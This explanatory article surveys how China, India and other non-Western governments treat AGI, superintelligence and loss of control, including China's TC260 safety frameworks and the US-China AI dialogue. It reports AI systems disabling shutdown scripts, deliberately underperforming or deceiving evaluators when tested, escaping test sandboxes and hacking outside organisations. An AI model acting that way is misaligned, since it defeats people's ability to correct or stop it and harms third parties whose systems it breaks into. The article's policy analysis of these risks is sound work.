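# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as policy concerns outside the West

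## What do AGI and superintelligence mean, and which policy communities are non-Western?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, from writing and programming to planning and scientific research. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI are all working towards AGI, and most of the public argument about how governments should respond comes from American and British companies, institutes and officials. Governments and researchers in China, India, the rest of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Gulf consider the same prospect from different circumstances. A few of these countries build the most advanced systems or supply chips and money to the companies that do, while most import systems developed elsewhere.

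### The terms

There is no agreed definition of AGI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the standard against which to score AI systems. They test each ability separately, using the kinds of tests that psychologists use on people, and combine the results into an "AGI Score" on which 100% means AGI. A system has to do well across the whole range of abilities, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that models of 2024 and 2025 did not meet this standard because they were poor at storing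 long-term memories, although they knew a great deal.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, prefer the term "highly capable AI", meaning systems that perform economically valuable tasks at or above the human level. Because this definition depends on economic value, a model with a poor memory might well qualify. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not really general either, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A claim that AGI has arrived, or that it is ten years off, may therefore be true or false depending on the definition.

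Superintelligence has had less of this attention. Bengio and colleagues' glossary has an entry for AGI but none for superintelligence. People usually mention the two together because an AI system as good as human researchers could do AI research, and so speed up the development of better systems. The size of that effect is uncertain.

"Frontier AI" is a more practical term. It refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models it covers changes every few months, but they are always real products from real companies, so a government can write rules for them without holding any opinion about AGI.

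Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its makers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI agent trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, so going to that place earned the same reward as getting the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate the game well, but it had learned the wrong goal. This is harmless in a game, but the worry is that the same kind of error could occur in a system that runs part of a power grid, or that can recognise when its makers are about to correct it.

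Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where getting control back would be extremely costly or impossible. They think this would require a system that can defeat human oversight, tends to use that ability, and is deployed with the access to do damage. People could also lose control more slowly, by handing over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer steer, even if no system ever resists them. Experts disagree widely about the severe cases. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

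By December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, recorded that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Incidents during tests then made it hard for officials to dismiss the risks as science fiction. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. These incidents were not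 loss of control in the severe sense, but they involved the same elements. In September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports. Days later the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among those who endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had initiated.

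### Three positions outside the West

"Non-Western" is a rough label of convenience that groups together China, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya, although they have very different things at stake. For AI policy, a country's position relative to frontier models matters most.

Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 13 from the rest of the world combined, according to figures cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. China also held 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, compared with 75% for the United States and 10% for all other countries. China is the only non-Western country with a large frontier AI industry subject to its own laws, so its government can require safety tests before a model is released.

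Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states are wealthy countries that use a lot of AI, supply something its developers need, or both. More than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI tools, according to Microsoft estimates that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. The estimates rest largely on data from Windows computers, adjusted for who owns one, so the exact figures may be off. South Korean firms are leading makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, a market in which the three largest suppliers hold over 60%. The Gulf states have capital and energy for data centres. All these governments have something to bargain with, though none can decide what an American or Chinese laboratory trains next.

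Most of Africa and Latin America and much of Asia rely mainly on imported AI systems, and adoption there is often below 10%. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes governments that depend on models they can neither build nor inspect, and whose safeguards may not suit local conditions. For example, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and fixing this is up to developers abroad. Many of these countries are also absent from the major discussions of AI governance. UN figures cited by the panel put the number of absent countries at 118, mostly in the Global South.

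The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Dependence on foreign models is also common in Europe, and the panel found that many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier systems, so on this point a small European country may have more in common with Chile than with the United States. India is hard to classify because it imports frontier models but does not intend to keep doing so. Its government is buying computing hardware through the national IndiaAI Mission, and The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* presented the panel's findings to Indian readers as a warning that countries without large-scale computing power risk becoming consumers of AI rather than creators.

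"Global South" is also imprecise. It usually covers the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) treat it less as a geographical category than as a polite label for regions that have long been weak in the world economy. They use it as shorthand for places with lower incomes, large informal economies and little control over strategic technology. Abungu and colleagues count more than 130 countries in the Global South and exclude China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore in a note. Leaving out China fits their argument, since they expect the gains from advanced AI to go mainly to rich countries and to China. The Chinese government, however, counts China as a developing country and presents it as a member of the Global South.

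Whether the Global South includes China changes the numbers. The Global South produced about a third of the world's notable AI models in 2025 if China is included, but at most 12% if it is not. The share without China is surely much lower than 12%, because the 13 models from "the rest of the world" include those from Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Claims about what "the Global South wants" need the same check. The word "Asian" can also mislead. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country behind the September call, but the list in Asianet Newsable also includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

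### Is it coming, is it dangerous, and is it worth a government's effort?

Someone who says that AGI is hype may mean that it will not arrive, that it will arrive but do little harm, or only that a health ministry in a poor country has more important things to do. Evidence that would settle one of these claims would not settle the others, although people often argue about them as if they were one question.

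Knowing whether AGI is coming would not settle whether it is dangerous, because people also disagree about how capable future systems will become, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. Most of the six dangers that Abungu and colleagues describe, including lost export income and stronger dictatorships, could arise without anyone losing control of AI, from systems that do exactly what their owners want. Lechuga López and Lara take no position on whether AGI is near, but they worry that increasingly capable systems could push poor people out of economic life, and they see signs of this in existing AI.

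Science alone cannot settle whether a particular government should spend effort on AGI and superintelligence, because two governments could agree about AI and still reach opposite decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that two finance ministries agree on all the facts. Both put the chance of AGI within ten years at 50% and the chance of catastrophe, if it comes, at 10%, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 5%. Each still has to ask how far its own money would lower that 5% or reduce the harm at home, and what else the money would buy. A government with frontier laboratories under its jurisdiction might lower the risk directly. One without them might achieve very little alone, but something by joining others.

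Governments also cannot wait for forecasters to finish. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed. Both mistakes do more harm where expertise and money are scarce.

### Who speaks for a country?

Much of what is called "the African view" or "the Chinese view" of AGI comes from people who do not speak for any government. Official statements, think-tank papers and scientists' opinions can all be informative, but about different things.

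An official statement shows what a government is willing to endorse, but it may show little else. Kenya's endorsement of the September call is good evidence that its government accepts the principle of human control over AI. It is weak evidence of how high the subject ranks there, because Finland and Norway launched the call. Singapore's position is a little clearer because its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave reasons, saying that the risks cross borders and the safeguards therefore require international cooperation. A budget line or a law would be better evidence of a government's priorities than either statement.

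The paper by Abungu and colleagues shows that researchers are making a case for concern on behalf of the Global South, but not that any government there accepts it. If anything, it suggests that governments don't, since the authors wrote to persuade governments that they say are preoccupied with other problems. Its lead authors have worked with the ILINA Program, a research programme on AI safety, and have links to Cambridge and Harvard. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own.

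Individual experts' views are even easier to mistake for their countries' policies. Maria Ressa, the Nobel laureate from the Philippines who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, told reporters that no expert can promise the most advanced systems will do as instructed (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Her judgement is serious because she had just overseen a review of the evidence, but it doesn't indicate the Philippine government's policy. The panel's members, who include two Chinese scientists and an Indian one, serve in a personal capacity.

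Sometimes a single document contains several kinds of statement. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia all nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but those experts gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The report also includes a foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who ties AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. A reader can cite the foreword as India's position, but the chapter on loss of control represents only the writers' views.

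A government's silence is the hardest response to interpret, and a missing signature is poor evidence that a government does not care. Neither China nor the United States joined the September call, yet The Straits Times reported that senior officials of the two countries had met the day before its release and pledged further talks on AI safety.

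## What does the Chinese government mean by losing control of AI?

China did not join the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, but by then its officials had been warning for three years that AI might escape human control. The Chinese word for this is *shikong* (失控), literally "lose control". People also use it for skidding cars, and it has no agreed technical meaning. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no definition of the word in Chinese writing on AI, so it worked from ordinary usage. It says control is lost when a machine stops following the rules or people's wishes, and also when people can no longer operate and manage it. A chatbot that discusses a banned subject is out of control in the first sense, even though people can still switch it off. A system that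 disables its own off switch is out of control in the second, more serious sense. Officials could mean either, and only the context shows which.

### The official wording from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries had to regulate AI to stop it "turning into a runaway wild horse". He wanted people to remain able to press a stop button at critical moments. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to be fatal unless governments stop its development. MIRI chose the statements to show that Beijing is open to cooperation, but it gives a reference for each one.

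The comparison of AI to a horse is still in use. *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (Cao, 2026), an article in the party newspaper Guangming Daily about the American models that hacked outside systems during tests, has a heading about AI slipping its reins. Chinese officials have treated AI in roughly this way ever since, as something useful as long as someone controls it.

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. It released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, partly to carry out a governance initiative that China had announced the year before, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an edition from the European standards project SESEC. TC260 wrote that nobody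 could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with people for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identifies this passage as China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario.

Version 2.0, published in September 2025, described a more specific scenario in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260 also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its governing principles, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted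 that an appendix listed human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

The same version also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The danger is that terrorists could get this knowledge from a system that does what they ask. TC260 was thus using the same phrase for the misuse of AI as for AI that disobeys people.

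TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete. The regulator released it in Jinan on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate its own progress, with models that learn and optimise by themselves and improve themselves recursively, each improvement making the next one easier. It adds that people should be on guard in case the speed and direction of the technology exceed what they can foresee and control. A year earlier the leap in intelligence was a future possibility, but TC260 now describes self-acceleration as under way.

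TC260 also writes that a model may, to finish a task, break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its testers, hide what it can do, or refuse a user's instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models that were ordered to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a better assessment. Others broke out of the test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores, which fits what OpenAI disclosed in July. TC260 concludes that such behaviour puts in doubt whether people can interrupt a system and whether safety tests are valid. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test, which is especially awkward for China because its approach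 relies heavily on testing.

TC260 lists deceiving evaluators and refusing to shut down as "inherent" risks, alongside hallucinations and unreliable safeguards. The possibility that AI escapes human control altogether is a "derivative" risk, grouped with AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics. TC260 therefore treats a model that ignores a shutdown order much like a defective product, and separately from a complete loss of human control.

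None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 is guidance, though regulators can use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. Wen attributed the new emphasis to the spread of agents since late 2025, because agents' online actions can now have physical effects. Guidance of this kind also tends to develop into formal standards. Sheehan and Singer point out that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and that some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the time version 2.0 came out.

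### Which kind of control did Xi Jinping mean?

Xi raised the subject himself on 17 July 2026, in his keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that it was necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech from a Stanford University project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. He had mentioned it in January at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, but in reference to future technologies in general.

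The older official term is "controllable" (*kekong*), which officials have used for years in several senses, most of which have little to do with rogue machines. It can refer to political control, where the party decides what a chatbot may tell people, or to cybersecurity, where no intruder can take over a system. Officials also call a technology controllable when it comes from Chinese suppliers, because a foreign government can't then cut it off. TC260 still raises that concern in version 3.0, where it lists the loss of foreign chips and software among AI's inherent risks and complains about countries that use export controls. Sometimes the word means that people can direct a system, correct it and switch it off, as an AI safety researcher would expect.

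Xi's words fit this last sense best. He connected loss of control with the speed of AI's progress, which has little to do with who makes the chips or what a chatbot may say about politics. He also asked for attention to "inherent and secondary" risks, which are TC260's categories ("secondary" and "derivative" translate the same Chinese word). Two months later, TC260 copied his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word into version 3.0. The list appears under the principle on preventing loss of control, just after a sentence about agents whose behaviour gets out of hand. TC260, whose job is to turn the leader's phrases into standards, evidently took him to be talking at least partly about how AI systems behave.

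TC260's category of inherent risks covers everything from hallucinations to chip supply, so Xi's use of it doesn't prove that he had deceptive models in mind. In the same passage he spoke of abuse and malicious use, which can happen even when an AI follows instructions. Arcesati was not convinced that China's leaders worry about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it. She pointed to an essay that the party's main theoretical journal published the day before the speech, in which human control seems to include preserving people's judgement and power in the age of AI. That is closer to a gradual loss of control than to a superintelligence resisting human control.

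Losing control of AI also has a political meaning. Sheehan and Singer list among the party's fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. The party expects to direct everything important in the country, so an AI that nobody can direct is a political problem whatever it does.

Regulators use the phrase for a more ordinary safety problem. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and at recovering from it, while users keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

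### The scientists and their association

Some of China's best-known AI scientists go well beyond the official wording. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, and that nobody has yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. In 2024, Zeng said a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, warned of "existential risks" in June 2025 and said large models will deceive people once the models are intelligent enough.

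MIRI says a third figure, Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, shares these concerns about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. But it quotes him as saying that existing international agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be, which someone could believe without expecting AI to kill anyone.

It is hard to know whether such warnings reach the leadership. The best evidence that they might is that Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. According to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, Zheng warned at the World AI Conference that July that AI could escape control by improving itself recursively. Fourteen months later, recursive self-improvement was in TC260's preface. Outsiders see only summaries of Politburo study sessions, so they can't tell whether Zheng gave the leaders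 the same warning.

Some evidence points the other way. Zeng co-led a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. The report discussed loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence and proposed emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* noted that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

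Zeng, Yao and Xue are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) considered its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but expected the association to face substantial challenges at home and growing tension abroad.

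CnAISDA can give foreign scientists and safety institutes a contact in China, and its leaders are eminent enough for officials to listen to them. But the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries make the rules, and CnAISDA cannot order a company to open up a model or stop training one. It is not clear that even the central government has the explicit legal power to order a company to stop training a model. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, but he acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law yet. CnAISDA's diplomatic role may also be shrinking. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new World AI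 Cooperation Organization would replace it as China's main international vehicle for AI safety.

### How high a priority is it?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that helps set AI standards, has treated loss of control as a fairly low priority. Its November 2025 report on AI safety proposed ranking risks by how severe they are, how likely they are, and how mature the technology behind them is. According to Concordia AI, AGI that becomes self-aware and escapes control ranked as a "medium-low" priority under this scheme, because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher because they are already happening, although they do less damage.

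AGI's low ranking is evidence that not all of the Chinese state is worried about AGI, but the method explains much of the result. A danger from a technology that does not exist yet will score low on both likelihood and maturity, however terrible it would be, so this type of ranking will tend to place AGI low until it is nearly here. CAICT seems to have recognized this problem, since it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation anyway. The ranking is also a year old and predates both the hacking incidents of July 2026 and version 3.0, so CAICT might well place the risk higher today.

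CAICT's tests reflect the same priorities as its ranking. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluations focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Its own safety benchmark had included topics such as a model's "appeal for power". But ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, found that the benchmark's update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only hallucination results.

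The Chinese state also wants the technology. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, counted six provincial-level governments with policies on AGI or large models, among them Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Those policies mainly promote development, although they have provisions on ethics and safety testing too. In version 3.0 itself TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the first priority. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar who in 2025 had urged China and the United States to cooperate on the existential risks of AI, told Guangming Daily in August 2026 that failing to develop is itself the greatest insecurity. (The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which makes this sound less paradoxical than it does in English.)

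A government can pursue AGI and guard against it at the same time, as the American laboratories say they do. But China's binding rules so far do little to guard against it. In *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, published in The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained that most of a company's duties depend on whether it offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Such a company may have to go through a security assessment and file with regulators before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. No Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory while it trains a model. American law does not either, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed it.

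Rules that apply only once a model is offered as a public service might not cover a Chinese laboratory whose unreleased model hacked other organisations during tests, as American models have done. Such an accident is a real possibility. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Some of this may change soon. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to a longer version of the Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

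### Worry, diplomacy or rivalry?

Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was written mainly for a domestic audience. This matters because documents written to impress foreigners would be poor evidence of what Chinese officials think. Version 2.0 had an official English translation and some language about international cooperation. But the regulator released it at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, and the previous version had already led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 also came out at Cybersecurity Week, and a government with only diplomacy in mind would have had little reason to describe tampered shutdown scripts to its own engineers. Two weeks before that release, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, had also called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments and attack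 real systems.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a more strategic explanation in the DigiChina forum. Lu argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials regarded the safety of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which applications run) as a distant concern, and that China still places only modest requirements on them. As Chinese models approached the frontier, China gained a reason to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns. The timing fits this explanation and honest worry equally well, since a country has more cause to fear frontier models once it is building them. Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

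Rivalry with the United States is another factor, and it was evident in mid-September 2026, just after Amodei and other American executives called for slower development of frontier AI. The state newspaper China Daily described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's version of the Reuters story. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering" on 14 September, the same day the regulator released version 3.0 with its warnings about self-improving AI. The next day, Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

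Guo's two statements are compatible. Beijing accepted that the danger exists but rejected the remedy, which it saw as a way of keeping China behind. Warnings about dangerous AI can also serve China's rivalry with the United States. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that week that advanced models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and concluded that China should strengthen every aspect of its AI security.

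Chinese officials are probably sincere when they say that AI systems must stay under control, because they keep issuing specific instructions about it to their own industry. There is much less reason to think that they expect a superintelligence to threaten humanity, or that they would hold back Chinese AI if they did. According to Reuters, Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but believe that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain its risks. A rule that set Chinese laboratories back, such as a standard for AI agents strict enough to delay a major launch, would be better evidence of how worried officials are than more speeches.

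### The talks with the United States

The two countries' leaders had discussed AI by November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden said publicly that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The 2026 dialogue came out of trade negotiations. Chinese and American teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, and China's commerce ministry announced afterwards that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would set up an AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations. The two sides had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

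Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text has the same commitments but calls the technology AI throughout. It was one item in the foreign ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarises it in a short paragraph.

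The American name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The two governments therefore did not set up talks about superintelligence in the usual sense. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes as neither confirming nor denying Trump's account.

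The written commitments therefore amount to a dialogue, a date for its next session and a channel for incidents. The channel could be useful if, for example, AI agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined this scenario and thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. However, the governments' published text does not define an incident or name the officials at each end. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too.

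Officials have described the talks more ambitiously. Bessent said that future sessions could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Early in November he added that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. These are topics one side hoped to discuss, and none of them appear in the September texts.

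Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

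## Why did India put development ahead of catastrophic risk?

Unlike China, India has no frontier AI laboratories for its regulators to worry about. *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis of the national budget by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, identifies American and Chinese models as the cutting edge of AI and describes India's approach as spreading AI through ordinary people's lives. When India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, its officials built the programme around that approach, and the programme hardly addressed the danger of losing control of AI.

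### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 as a discussion of the existential risks of frontier AI. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection of essays on the Delhi summit, Singh describes how the subject broadened at Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, until AI's real-world impact became the main subject in Delhi.

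India helped shift the focus of the AI summits towards development before it hosted one itself. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Paris statement still called for AI to be safe and secure, but its first listed priority was access to AI, to reduce digital divides. Business Standard's *AI Action Summit in Paris calls for human-centric approach towards AI use* (2025) reports that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

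The Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South, as Nolan noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Its three themes, called sutras, were People, Planet and Progress. Seven working groups, or chakras, dealt with skills, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources and social good, so anything about advanced AI escaping control had to fit under "trusted AI".

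### What the governments signed

The AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted a declaration that says very little about catastrophic risk and does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "frontier" or "AGI". In the short section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories say that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better. They recognise the value of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which is under a thousand words long. The signatories also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that is optional to use. The section on resilience is mostly about energy.

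*Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP story published by Free Malaysia Today, described the summit's declaration as cautious about dangers ranging from misinformation to devastating new pathogens, though the declaration named none of them.

According to AFP, India delayed the declaration's release by a day to collect more signatures, and 86 countries had signed by then. The official list now has 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on an Indian government information portal, gives a total of 91 but doesn't list the signatories. The official list includes China, Russia, Britain and the United States, but not Nigeria, South Africa or Pakistan.

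The United States endorsed the declaration, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, took this as proof that AI companies approved of the agenda. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, thought it mattered that there were any commitments at all, but wanted countries to build on them with binding law to protect their people from unacceptable risks imposed by AI companies.

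Russell was not alone in asking for more than the text India wanted countries to sign, which contained no regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for urgent regulation at the summit, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

India is not to blame for every omission, because more than 80 governments had to accept the wording, including an American one that had walked away from the previous text. India's own AI programme has a pillar called "Safe and Trusted AI", while the declaration's heading has "Secure" instead of "Safe", which suggests that negotiators removed a word India was happy to use. The sutras and chakras are better evidence of what India wanted, because India chose them. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) counts the result as a diplomatic success, in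 which India found a distinctive role by putting capacity building, technology transfer and equal participation first. It adds that the summit encouraged companies to make voluntary commitments, including to invest in safety research and take part in evaluations in many languages.

### The case for putting development first

The fullest official statement of India's reasoning came three months before the summit. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had appointed a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to write national guidance on AI. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adopted seven principles, or sutras. One is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that, all else being equal, India should prefer responsible innovation to caution. The government was still promoting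 this principle on the eve of the summit, when a summary from its press office, also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines* (PIB, 2026), listed it among the key takeaways.

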